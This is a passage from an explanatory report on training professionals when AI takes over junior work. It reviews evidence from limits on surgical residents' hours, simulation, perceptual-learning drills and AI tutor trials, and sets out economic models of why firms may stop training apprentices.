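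New surgeons treat sicker patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have been misleading. In the later period, 5.4% of new surgeons' patients died within 30 days, compared with 2.7% of experienced surgeons' patients at the same hospitals. But about 53% of the new surgeons' patients had arrived as emergencies, while only 23% of the experienced surgeons' patients had.

Kelz and colleagues picked ten of each new surgeon's patients at random so that the busiest surgeons wouldn't dominate the results. They paired each new surgeon with an experienced one at the same hospital who did similar operations. Then they matched the ten patients with ten of the experienced surgeon's, so that the two sets had the same operations and similar ages, illnesses and risks of dying. The final comparison used 43,980 pairs of patients, a small part of the original 1.48 million.

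| Matched patients | New surgeons trained before the reform | New surgeons trained after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, new surgeons | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Deaths, experienced surgeons | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Odds ratio, new against experienced | 1.13 | 1.06 |

Before the reform, patients of new surgeons had 13% higher odds of dying (deaths divided by survivors) than matched patients of experienced surgeons (odds ratio 1.13, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.22). After the reform, their odds were 6% higher (odds ratio 1.06, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.16). The 6% difference could be due to chance, because its confidence interval includes 1, which would mean equal odds in both groups.

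The first gap is statistically significant and the second isn't, but that doesn't prove that new surgeons improved. To test whether the gap changed, we need to compare the two odds ratios. Dividing 1.06 by 1.13 gives about 0.94. Kelz and colleagues estimate 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.05, so the change in the gap wasn't significant. At the upper end of that interval, the odds of death would have risen by 5%, or about three extra deaths per thousand operations. The study therefore rules out a serious harm somewhat better than Jena's does.

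Other measures did get slightly worse. Relative to experienced surgeons' patients, new surgeons' patients spent nine minutes longer under anaesthesia after the reform than before it, and their care cost $255 more. They also had 8% higher odds of an unusually long hospital stay, because long stays became rarer in both groups but fell more among experienced surgeons' patients. Kelz and colleagues suggest that surgeons trained after the reform may keep patients in hospital longer to avoid readmitting them.

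Less practice among new surgeons could explain the extra nine minutes, but part of the difference may come from experienced surgeons getting faster. Experienced surgeons in the later period had been working for about 21 years on average, compared with 19 in the earlier period, and each performed more of these operations.

The study also did not account for fellowships, the specialised training that many surgeons now take after residency, where some of the new surgeons may have made up for lost practice. Only about a quarter of the new surgeons in the national register met the study's conditions, which included performing at least ten eligible operations at one hospital. Any who avoided operating because they felt unprepared would be missing from the results.

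### Fewer operations, or different ones

Ashraf and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of general surgery, 23 of them American, and calculated that residents' total number of major operations fell by an average of only 0.6% after their hours were capped. A surgeon quoted in Jena's essay describes a much larger difference. The surgeon remembers working about 120 hours a week and finishing residency with twice as many operations as today's 900 or so.

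That average covers results ranging from a 63% fall to a 60% rise. Eight of the 16 American studies that counted total major operations found a fall, seven found no change and one found a rise. The average gives most weight to a few national studies with thousands of residents each. These cover overlapping years, so they probably count many residents more than once. Studies published after 2011 rarely found a fall, perhaps because hospitals had learned to fit the same number of operations into fewer hours.

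But the kinds of operation changed. Trauma operations fell the most, while operations on skin and soft tissue rose by 68%. An emergency operation on a crash victim and a simple skin procedure count equally toward a resident's total, but they teach very different things. Shorter hours may be partly responsible for the drop in trauma operations, because much trauma surgery happens at night. Surgeons have also learned to treat more injuries without operating, and Ashraf and colleagues suspect that residents now do simpler work partly because there are more fellows to take the harder cases.

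Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, reviewed 108 studies across medicine and found a less reassuring but very uncertain result. In the six general surgery studies they could combine, the number of operations residents performed fell by 0.65 standard deviations after the limits. That would be a substantial loss, but the confidence interval runs from a tiny increase to a fall of 1.34, so the studies don't settle whether there was one. In other surgical specialties, ten studies found a fall, eight no significant change and three a rise. Most of the 108 studies had a high risk of bias, and more than half covered a single hospital.

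Operation counts also leave out what residents do after surgery. One study in the review found that after Europe introduced a 48-hour week, fewer residents followed up on patients they had operated on. A surgeon who never sees how a patient recovers misses some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for sound judgment.

### Exam results and complaints from seniors

Exam results were mixed. Of six studies in the review by Daitch and colleagues, four found no significant change in residents' scores, one found an improvement, and one found a small decline. Philibert describes a study in which neurosurgery residents did worse on their certifying exam after the reform. Kelz and colleagues cite research showing higher failure rates on certifying exams.

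In their own data, the share of new surgeons' patients whose surgeon was certified also fell, from 79% before the reform to 70% after it. Among experienced surgeons' patients, the share rose from 89% to 93%. The drop could be because more new surgeons failed the certification exam or because they took it later.

An exam can miss a loss of surgical skill. According to The Hospitalist, researchers who compared surgical residents' exam scores under different shift rules doubted that the exams could measure the quality of surgical training.

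Fellowship directors are the harshest critics of new surgeons. In a survey that Kelz and colleagues cite, directors said that 30% of new surgeons arrived unable to perform a common, simple procedure independently, and they considered 66% unable to operate unsupervised for 30 minutes of a major procedure. Without the same figures for surgeons who trained before 2003, we can't tell how much of this is new. Kelz and colleagues think the directors may mostly be seeing ordinary inexperience. But directors watch new surgeons at work, so they can notice weaknesses that haven't yet harmed a patient and wouldn't show up in a study of deaths.

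The complaints and the death rates could both be accurate if senior doctors were helping more. Philibert notes that some improvements in patient safety may come from senior staff doing more, which can leave residents with less to do. She argues that residents have to be immersed in patient care to learn, "not bobbing gently at the surface in the interest of safety." Beane saw a similar conflict between safety and practice in robotic surgery.

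### Trials that kept the 80-hour week

Two national randomised trials of residents' hours are weaker tests of reduced practice than before-and-after comparisons, although randomised trials usually give stronger evidence. The FIRST trial covered 119 surgery programmes, and iCOMPARE covered 63 in internal medicine. In both trials, some programmes followed the 2011 limits on shifts and others could schedule longer shifts and shorter breaks, but all kept the 80-hour weekly cap. The trials therefore tested how to divide up residents' hours much more than how many hours residents need.

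Even the difference in shifts was modest. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements*, an ACGME-commissioned review by Lark, Airhart and colleagues, reports that surgical residents in the flexible programmes used the extra freedom only once or twice a month.

In the iCOMPARE trial, the share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. Silber, Bellini and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept flexible shifts as safe enough if they were worse by no more than one percentage point (*Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*, 2019). The upper limit of the estimated difference was 0.93 points, so flexible shifts met that standard. But a difference of that size would mean about nine extra deaths per thousand patients. According to PSNet's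 *Education outcomes from a duty-hour flexibility trial in internal medicine* (2018), residents in the two groups spent similar amounts of time on patient care and education, and their exam scores did not differ.

FIRST also found no significant difference in deaths or serious complications. Its researchers took this as support for flexible shifts, but according to PSNet, an accompanying editorial argued that the stricter limits had done no harm and there was no compelling reason to abandon them. This result can support either policy, and it doesn't show what would happen if residents did far less work.

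Both trials also measured patient outcomes while the residents were still training and senior doctors were responsible for the care. The studies by Jena and Kelz are more useful here because they followed doctors into independent practice, even though those doctors were not randomly assigned to long or short hours.

A third trial shows that shorter shifts can lead to more errors if the workload stays the same. ROSTERS, which covered children's intensive care at six hospitals, found that residents on shifts of up to 16 hours made more serious errors than those working 24 hours or more. The results were worse where workloads were heavier. Lark and colleagues suggest that residents on shorter shifts had to hand over patients more often and do the same work in less time. Philibert reports that after the national limits, residents took part in fewer educational activities while the demands of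 patient care increased. An employer who shortens juniors' hours without reducing their other duties may cut the teaching first.

### Trimming practice and removing it

The 2003 reform counts against the idea that every hour of junior work is essential. But even after the reform, a three-year residency at 65 hours a week for 48 weeks a year came to more than 9,000 hours. Jena suggests that the hours beyond the cap may lie on the "flat of the curve", where more practice adds little skill.

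The earlier figures on robotic prostate surgery show how this could work. The estimated risk of leaving cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue fell by five percentage points between a surgeon's 10th and 250th operations, and by seven more over the next 1,750. The risk therefore fell about five times as much per operation in the first period as in the second. If other skills follow a similar pattern, trainees who miss the last quarter of their practice lose much less skill than they gained in the first quarter.

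The hours that residents lost were probably also among the least useful for learning. In *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, 2,737 first-year residents filled in monthly reports. In months with five or more shifts of at least 24 hours, their odds of reporting a serious error due to fatigue were 7.5 times as high as in months with no such shifts. The residents were reporting their own errors, but someone that tired is unlikely to be learning much.

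In *Shortening trainee doctor hours hasn't harmed patients* (Johnson, 2019), the surgeon Karl Bilimoria says training became more efficient partly because hospitals cut residents' paperwork and hired more nurse practitioners. Residents were also supervised more closely and could practise on simulators. The studies of new doctors measured the combined effect of shorter hours and these other changes, so they don't show what shorter hours would have done alone.

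AI doesn't select tasks in this way. A contract-review tool takes over the reading an associate would do while alert as well as the reading they would do while tired. The firm may save money without giving the associate anything else to learn from. Cutting the number of contracts associates read by hand from 300 to 225 would be roughly comparable to the cut in internal medicine residents' hours, but cutting it to zero would not be.

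Even countries with much stricter limits have only reduced hands-on practice. A resident on a 48- or 50-hour week still examines patients and assists at operations. Switzerland introduced a 50-hour week for residents in 2005. *Resident work hour restrictions do not improve patient safety in surgery* (Businger, Laffer and Kaderli, 2012) reports that a preliminary study at a large Swiss hospital detected no improvement in patient safety. But the paper examines whether rested residents make fewer mistakes, not how good they later become. Only three of the 26 studies Ashraf and colleagues reviewed were European.

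The trainees Beane studied got 90% to 95% less practice in robotic surgery than in open surgery, and few became good at it. Beane relied on senior surgeons' opinions, while Jena and Kelz counted deaths, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, it is plausible that people can lose a quarter of their practice with little visible harm, but not nine-tenths.

Deaths can also stay the same when individual doctors get worse. Jena told Johnson that teamwork and technology have reduced each doctor's effect on patients. Lark and colleagues similarly write that residents' mistakes, such as errors in ordering medication, are hard to study because hospitals have several layers of protection against them. Suppose new doctors make mistakes that would kill 10 patients in every thousand, but colleagues catch nine out of ten. If less training raised the number of mistakes to 12, deaths would rise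 from 1 per thousand to 1.2. The doctors would be making 20% more mistakes, but deaths would rise by only 0.02 percentage points, which is far too small a change for either study to detect.

This matters especially for supervising AI, which largely involves catching others' mistakes. The new doctors in these studies worked alongside senior colleagues who had trained under the old, longer hours. If the reform had made new doctors worse at spotting errors, those colleagues could have covered for them. Law firms that stopped training associates would have the same protection as long as their current partners stayed.

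Jena, by contrast, told Johnson that as computers do more of the diagnosis and treatment, it should be an open question whether doctors need 80 hours a week of training, and that perhaps they could do with less. Less training would make sense if computers could do the work reliably or if doctors could learn to check them in less time. But the studies of shorter hours tested neither possibility, because the doctors in them had still learned to make diagnoses themselves.

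The first internists to train entirely under the cap finished in 2006, so many are now senior enough to supervise others. Researchers could test whether these internists catch residents' mistakes as well as older colleagues do, but few seem to have done so. Of the 24 recent studies that Lark and colleagues reviewed, only one followed long-term outcomes, and it measured surgical residents' satisfaction.

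## Can expertise be built without the junior job?

Some expertise can be built without the junior job. Simulators and short drills with feedback have taught people to carry out medical procedures and recognise common faults, sometimes very quickly. But most trials tested people soon after training, and many of them were also doing real work. There is much less evidence that exercises prepare people for problems the trainers didn't foresee, which AI supervisors will sometimes face.

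### Practising on a simulator

On a hospital ward, the patient's needs come before the student's. With a simulator, the teacher can choose the case, stop halfway through and let the student fail. In one version, called mastery learning, students practise until they reach a set standard, whereas a hospital placement ends on a fixed date whatever they have learned.

*Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals* (Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook, 2023) combined 59 randomised trials involving doctors, nurses and students. People who trained with simulators scored 0.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.00) than people who learned the same topic through traditional didactic teaching, such as lectures. The tests took place outside the simulator, and some involved real patients. But the trials show only that practice works better than didactic teaching, which people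 who defend junior work already believe.

Prothero, Abdulmohdi and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing*, combined 21 studies in which nursing students learned the same skills either through simulation or in clinical practice. The simulation groups scored 0.96 standard deviations higher, a suspiciously large difference. The results vary widely between studies, and small studies with disappointing results seem to be missing. Prothero and colleagues rate the evidence as very low quality and don't trust the size of the effect.

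They also write that no study found simulation to be worse, but one study in their results appears to have found just that. It had about 20 students per group, and those who learned in clinical practice had a median practical-skills score of 88.6, compared with 73.1 for those who learned in a skills laboratory.

The largest study in the review is easier to interpret. Hayden and colleagues followed 847 nursing students whose courses used simulation for 10%, 25% or 50% of clinical training, and found little difference in how many passed. But more students withdrew from the groups with more simulation. In the 50% group, 31 no longer wished to take part, compared with seven in the 10% group. Many American states now let nursing schools replace up to half of the required clinical hours with simulation. Like the cap on doctors' hours, this reduces hands-on practice without removing it.

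Skills learned on a simulator can carry over to patients. In *Simulated-based training for ultrasound-guided popliteal sciatic nerve block*, residents who learned to numb a nerve in the leg had a median score of 28.3 in their last simulated session and 26.5 on a real patient, though they took longer with the patient. According to *Establishing a skills laboratory in a Brazilian University Hospital*, residents who had trained on simulators responded better to cardiac arrests, and their patients had fewer catheter infections.

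*Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* notes that evidence on how simulation training affects deaths and serious complications is still limited to small studies with short follow-up. *Clinical simulation in health education*, a review of such training, reports that people retested much later had lost some of what they learned.

Airlines rely on simulators even more. An experienced pilot can qualify on a new type of aircraft entirely in a full-flight simulator, a replica cockpit that moves. The pilot can then fly the real aircraft for the first time with passengers on board and a training captain in the next seat. But that pilot has already flown other aircraft for years. Beginners still do some of their training in the air, even on courses built around simulators.

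Simulating legal work should be much cheaper than simulating a cockpit. In *Process*, Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990) distinguish physical fidelity, which is how closely a simulator resembles the real system, from psychological fidelity, which is whether it poses the same problems. A copy of an old contract has perfect physical fidelity. Psychological fidelity is harder to achieve, because in a real deal nobody has planted a problem in the documents for the lawyer to find, and the client may have forgotten to mention the most important fact.

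### Faults that nobody foresaw

Jelsma and Bijlstra built a simulated alcohol distillery because automated plants go wrong too rarely for operators to practise on the job. The experimenter could choose from seven kinds of malfunction, such as a stuck valve or a leak. The operator had to notice the problem, find its cause and stabilise the plant.

Somebody had to program each of those seven malfunctions. Bainbridge saw this as a limit of every simulator, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how it would affect the plant. She added that learning to recognise particular faults doesn't prepare people for unfamiliar ones.

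Bainbridge's answer was to teach general strategies. Trainers can give trainees rare faults that are new to them, so that the trainees practise working out an answer from what they already know. Written procedures can't replace this training, because they don't cover every possibility. She thought it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to provide intelligence.

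A law firm that builds exercises from its contract tool's past mistakes will run into the same limit. Associates could become very good at finding consent requirements hidden in definitions, only for a new version of the tool to make different mistakes. It may be better to teach them to ask what could stop the sale, and then to check whether the tool's table answers that question. Junior work doesn't expose anyone to every fault either, but real contracts contain surprises that no trainer chose.

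### Studying solved problems

In 1985, the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared students who practised solving algebra problems with students who spent part of that time studying problems with the solutions written out. Studying these worked examples took less time, and those students then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. The advantage disappeared when the new problems had a different structure. Sweller argued that beginners who hunt for a solution use up the attention they need to learn the method.

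Worked examples also become less useful as people learn, because those who already know the steps gain little from reading them again. In experiments with trade apprentices that Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues published in 2001, beginners learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. That advantage disappeared as the apprentices gained experience, and solving problems could then become the better method.

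This fits with the cover-letter experiments described earlier, in which people learned from seeing a good letter. A new associate might start by reading finished contract reviews that explain each decision, then fill in the missing parts of others, and finally do whole reviews alone. AI could produce the examples cheaply, but a lawyer would have to check them, because a beginner can't tell a good example from a bad one. An associate who only reads the tool's finished tables would not get past the first stage.

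### A thousand X-rays in under an hour

The psychologist Philip Kellman and his colleagues developed a faster way to teach people to recognise patterns. Their perceptual learning modules, described in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, show one example after another and adjust to the learner's performance, without teaching explicit rules. In one experiment, medical students classified images of skin tissue as normal or diseased and learned after each answer whether they were right. Their accuracy rose by about 13% after a median of 15 minutes' training.

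Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, tried a similar method on about 140 people with no medical training. The participants looked at hip X-rays and said whether each showed a fracture. After a wrong answer, they saw the image again with arrows pointing to any fracture. The researchers estimated that the five best novices would need about 1,121 images, or 52 minutes, to match qualified radiologists, who had 8.5 years of experience on average.

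After as many as 1,280 images, the average novice had not caught up with even the first- and second-year residents. The comparison included only five radiologists and five residents, and it tested a single yes-or-no question. Chen and colleagues removed images with metal implants or with fractures caused by bone tumours, but a hospital radiologist has to read those too and notice anything else wrong with the patient.

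Still, training that takes only an hour doesn't have to replace a radiologist to be worthwhile. The experiments also suggest how to design it. Showing each image twice worked as well as showing twice as many different images. Training people only on the harder images made them less accurate than training them on a normal mixture, which surprised the researchers. *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* suggests that people may detect abnormalities better if they first learn what normal images look like.

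Some of this learning doesn't carry over to new cases. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, people learned partly about tumours in general and partly about the particular images they had practised on. A firm could build a similar drill for telling standard clauses from unusual ones, but a clause is often dangerous because of another clause forty pages away.

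### Looking for planted mistakes

The most direct way to practise supervising is to check work that contains deliberate mistakes. At airports, software already adds images of guns and bombs to the X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. This gives screeners quick feedback on threats they might otherwise never see in their careers.

It also helps with a problem that many exercises ignore, which is that people become worse at finding things that are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. In the hip experiment, half of the images showed a fracture. An associate who finds most of the errors in a training exercise full of them may miss a much larger share in the output of a tool that is nearly always right.

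Planting mistakes in live work is risky. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A law firm would also have to make sure it removed every planted error before the client saw the table. It could avoid both problems by using copies of old contracts and telling associates that some tables contain errors, though the associates would then be more alert than usual.

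The joystick experiment suggested that practice at finding errors may also be a poor substitute for doing the task. Nobody seems to have run a trial in which junior professionals train on planted AI errors for months and then check real output.

Firms could also make juniors attempt the task before they see the AI's answer. The best recent test, the trial with health claims that Trattner describes, found no benefit a week later. The method also takes time. Bainbridge describes a study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. A firm might reasonably ask this of an associate on one contract in ten, as training, but doing it on every contract would lose most of the time the tool saves.

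### Three trials of AI tutors

AI could also do some of the teaching. Three randomised trials of AI tutors published in 2026 gave very different results, mostly because of how people used the tutors.

The most encouraging trial, reported in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), involved 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes used a version of Google's AI model that asks guiding questions. Over about eight weeks, scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the exams.

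Teachers ran these lessons, setting the goals, putting students in pairs to work with the AI, and leading a discussion afterwards. The classes averaged about 15 hours of use. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that requests for solutions fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. The trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the lesson format or the tablets and computers. Students who were already good at mathematics gained most, which would be a problem for a firm that wanted the tutor to help its weakest juniors.

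*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Students in remedial mathematics sessions used Khan Academy, an online practice site, with an AI tutor that coached them without giving answers. Their scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the same as with Khan Academy alone. Almost all tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. Many of the messages were just an answer or a click on a suggested question.

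The third trial seemed to show harm. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) gave some instructors at the University of Maryland an AI assistant for their courses. Compared with other classes in the same course, classes with the assistant had grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and recorded participation in online course activities 0.90 standard deviations lower. The conference version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports that grades across all the courses were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that was only marginally significant.

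But Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those did so only once. If these students accounted for the whole fall in grades, and made up the same share of the matched classes, their own grades would have had to drop by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15), which is hard to believe. There were only 15 instructors in each group, so differences in how they taught or marked may explain some of the result. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it. The trial is therefore weak evidence for or against AI tutoring.

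Another study by Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also suggests that teachers matter. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that about 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to an AI tutor for problems their teachers assigned. The half who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who did less. The study wasn't randomised, so the difference may reflect keener students practising more.

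None of these students was learning a profession, but a firm that gives its associates an AI tutor to use on their own is doing roughly what the Maryland instructors did. To copy the Sierra Leone lessons, a partner would have to choose the exercises and discuss them with associates afterwards. The tutor would therefore save less of the partner's time than the firm might hope.

### Explaining a paper on camera

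Whatever replaces junior work, employers will need a way to tell whether people have learned anything, because AI can now produce the finished work that used to be evidence of it. Theoretical computer scientists already have this problem. *Explaining the New Policies*, published by STOC, a leading conference in the field, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. STOC received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

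STOC now requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the results, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author must give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. The conference has also limited each author to five submissions, made all submissions public and ended anonymous reviewing. It describes the changes as experiments and will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027.

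A good talk is some evidence of understanding, but an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. Nobody asks questions during a recording, so the author never has to say what would happen if one step of the proof were different. An associate's supervisor can ask that kind of question. Explaining why a correct proof works is also easier than finding the gap in a wrong one. To test whether an associate can supervise, a firm could give them a faulty table and ask what is missing.

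### What may still take the real job

Exercises work best for judgments that come up often and can be checked soon, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, whether a clause is standard, or whether an AI's table has left out a contract that requires consent. Exercises can cover more of these cases in a week than a job does, and give feedback on every one. Working out why an AI made a mistake is harder to teach this way, but old cases and Bainbridge's general strategies are a reasonable start.

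It is less clear that exercises can teach people to act on what they notice, which some people in the drone experiment were slow to do. A supervisor may have to tell a client that the signing must wait because of a suspicion that could be wrong. Being wrong in an exercise has no real consequences. Rehearsing may still make that conversation easier, but the associate will probably need to have it with a real client at some point.

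Another reason clients are hard to simulate is that whoever plays them works from a description of what the client wants, and finding that out is a large part of a lawyer's work. This applies whether a law firm uses AI or hires actors, as medical schools do to play patients. Real clients change their minds, leave things out and disagree with their own colleagues.

People don't always learn well on the job either when results take years to appear, as with the software designs mentioned earlier. They can sometimes learn more from old files. A partner could give an associate a ten-year-old contract, ask which clause was most likely to cause a dispute, and then reveal what happened. The associate would learn in an afternoon what the original lawyers waited years to find out, though not how a different clause would have worked out.

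Almost all of these exercises need an expert to choose the cases, write the answers and explain the mistakes. Firms still have those experts, but clients don't pay for the time a partner spends on an exercise.

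## Will employers still train juniors if AI does the junior work?

Employers will probably keep training juniors in work where a fully trained person produces much more than AI alone. Where the difference is small, many could stop, because juniors' routine work has traditionally covered the cost of training them, and AI now does that work cheaply. This conclusion comes mostly from economic models, and nobody has measured the quantities that would show which professions are at risk. Britain and Singapore already have schemes that encourage employers to train, and IBM plans to hire more juniors, but most other remedies are only proposals.

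### Why firms hesitate to pay for training

In 1964 the economist Gary Becker explained why firms hesitate to pay to teach general skills, which are as useful to a rival as to the firm that taught them. Suppose a law firm spends $300,000 teaching an associate to negotiate mergers. The associate is now worth more to other law firms too, and a rival that spent nothing on the training can offer a higher salary. The first firm has to match the offer or lose the associate, and either way it doesn't get its money back.

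The associate gains most from the training and could pay for it, but few beginners have $300,000. Borrowing is difficult too, because a bank can't take a person's judgment as collateral. The employer can't rely on a promise to pay later either. Kellogg Insight, describing a model by Rayo and the economist Drew Fudenberg, gives the example of a cook who learns everything a chef can teach, then opens a restaurant and pays the chef nothing.

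Beginners therefore do routine work for less than it is worth to the employer, in exchange for training. The accounts below use the middle of Garicano's range for a first-year associate's contract review, and the other figures are invented.

| One associate, one year | Before AI | AI does 60% of the hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hours billed at $500 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Income from clients | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
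| Salary and overheads | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Partner's teaching time, 300 hours at $1,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Left for the firm | $300,000 | −$300,000 |

The firm breaks even at 1,400 hours, so it loses money on training the associate if AI does more than 30% of the associate's billable work. The firm might recover that loss once the associate is more skilled, but by then a rival can hire the associate away.

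The associate could also spend the freed hours on harder work, if able to do it. In Silicon Continent, Garicano describes a "supervision threshold". People below it compete with AI, while those above it can direct AI and catch its mistakes. Juniors used to do work worth their pay during the years it took to cross that threshold.

Becker's problem doesn't stop all training. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in 1998 that firms will pay for some general skills if rivals can't easily tell how good a worker is. A partner knows which associate spotted the consent requirement hidden in a definition, but a rival sees only a CV and may offer less than the associate's work is worth. The firm can then pay less than that too, and recover some of the cost of training.

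### Why a master takes so long to teach

Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, worked out how a profit-seeking master would train a novice who is free to leave. At the start, the master gives away enough knowledge for the novice to produce 1/e (about 37%) of a fully trained worker's output. The novice earns the rest of the knowledge by working, and the training takes longer than necessary.

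A simplified version of the model shows where the number comes from. Suppose a fully trained worker produces 1 unit a year, training lasts T years, and the master and the novice both discount future income at a rate of r a year. After t years, the novice can leave and produce x(t) a year from then on, or stay and produce 1 unit a year once training ends. Staying is worthwhile only if x(t) is no more than e^(−r(T − t)). If the master teaches up to that limit and keeps everything the novice produces during training, the novice's work is worth T × e^(−rT) to the master at the start. That value is highest when T = 1/r, so the novice starts out producing 1/e units a year.

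A longer apprenticeship gives the master more years of labour, but the novice will stay that long only if the master holds back more knowledge at the start, which makes the novice less productive during those years.

If a fully trained lawyer produces $1 million a year and r is 20%, training lasts five years. The associate starts out producing about $370,000 a year, and the five years of work are worth about $1.84 million to the firm when training begins. Real associates receive a salary, so they pay for training with the part of their output that the firm keeps.

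### Above and below the threshold

In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the two opposing effects of AI mentioned earlier as a rising floor and a rising ceiling. The floor is what a firm can get done without an associate, and as it rises, "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing." But the ceiling, which is what a well-trained associate can do, rises too.

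In their newer model, Garicano and Rayo combine the two effects in the expertise leverage ratio, which is a fully trained worker's output divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. They prove that if the ratio is above e, training is at least as profitable as before AI. If the ratio is below e, training gets shorter and may be less profitable than before.

The next table applies the simplified model to two invented cases, again with r at 20%.

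| | Before AI | Ratio above e | Ratio below e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained lawyer's yearly output | $1 million | $3 million | $1.2 million |
| Yearly output of a novice who just outperforms AI | – | $0.8 million | $1 million |
| Expertise leverage ratio | – | 3.75 | 1.2 |
| Associate's yearly output at the start | $0.37 million | $1.1 million | $1 million |
| Length of training | 5 years | 5 years | 11 months |
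| Value of the associate's work to the firm | $1.84 million | $5.52 million | $0.91 million |

When the ratio is 3.75, the associate starts at $1.1 million (1/e of $3 million). That is above the level AI has reached, so AI takes none of the work that pays for the training. The apprenticeship lasts as long as before and is worth three times as much.

When the ratio is 1.2, the firm would like to start the associate at 1/e of $1.2 million, or about $440,000, but AI can already do that work. The associate becomes useful only at $1 million, and by then has little left to learn, so the firm has little left to sell. Suppose it costs the firm $1 million to recruit an associate and bring them to their starting level. Before AI, the firm would have made $840,000 on each associate. Now it would lose about $90,000.

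The danger in this model is that the firm won't hire the associate at all. A shorter apprenticeship is not bad in itself, because masters drag training out, and an associate who qualifies in 11 months has saved four years.

Training can also be profitable when the ratio is below e. If a trained lawyer produced $2.4 million and a novice who just outperforms AI produced $1.2 million, the ratio would be 2, but the associate's work would still be worth about $4.2 million to the firm. To judge whether training is profitable, a firm with a ratio of 2 would also need to know how much the two outputs had grown since AI arrived.

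The simplified model leaves out the cost of training associates to their starting level. In the favourable case, they have to start at three times the old starting output, and someone has to teach them that much before they earn anything. Rayo would have universities do more of this training, since they could teach general principles that help graduates direct AI and judge its output. But if AI keeps improving on its own, the level graduates need to reach will keep rising too.

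### Enough jobs but worse teachers

Garicano and Rayo's model covers one master and one novice, while Ide's describes a whole economy in which novices acquire the skill of the expert they work beside. People in Ide's model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert needs more than one novice, so the best experts pass their skill to more people in every generation, and the weakest can't afford to hire anyone.

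If a project needs N units of routine work and machines do I of them, each working expert hires N − I novices. In the long run, output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ per period. The exponent θ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when exceptional experts are more common.

In Ide's numerical example, N is 2.7, I is 1 and θ is 0.5. Each expert hires an average of 1.7 novices, and output grows by about 30% per period (1.7^0.5 ≈ 1.30). The discount rate implies that a period is about ten years. When machines become able to do another 0.5 units of the work, twice as productively as novices, each expert hires an average of 1.2 novices and growth falls to about 10% per period (1.2^0.5 ≈ 1.10).

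| Periods after the new automation | Output compared with no new automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

Output jumps at first because machines do the work better than the novices they replace, and those novices can go to other experts, who start producing too. Every novice has a job throughout, but growth then slows because these experts are less skilled, and the novices who learn from them later become weaker teachers.

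The best experts would keep more novices if novices could pay enough for the position. In the model, novices have no savings and can't borrow, and wages can't fall below zero, so they can offer only their routine labour, which automation makes less valuable. An expert who automates therefore ignores much of what the novice would have gained over a career. Whether society loses overall depends on how much weight people give to later generations.

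Ide points out that McKinsey accepts only 0.6% of its applicants and Boston Consulting Group about 1%, as you would expect if beginners badly wanted to learn from the best experts but couldn't pay for a place. But good salaries and a famous name also attract applicants. These firms could cut salaries a long way before reaching the model's limit of a zero wage. Ide interprets "zero wage" more loosely, to include very long hours for the pay.

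In an extension of the model, automation can also speed up growth if it frees enough of the best experts' time. Suppose an excellent partner supervises one deal with four associates, and with AI each deal needs only two. If she can now run three deals at once, she teaches six associates, but if she can run only one and a half, she teaches three. She has to run more than twice as many deals to teach more people than before.

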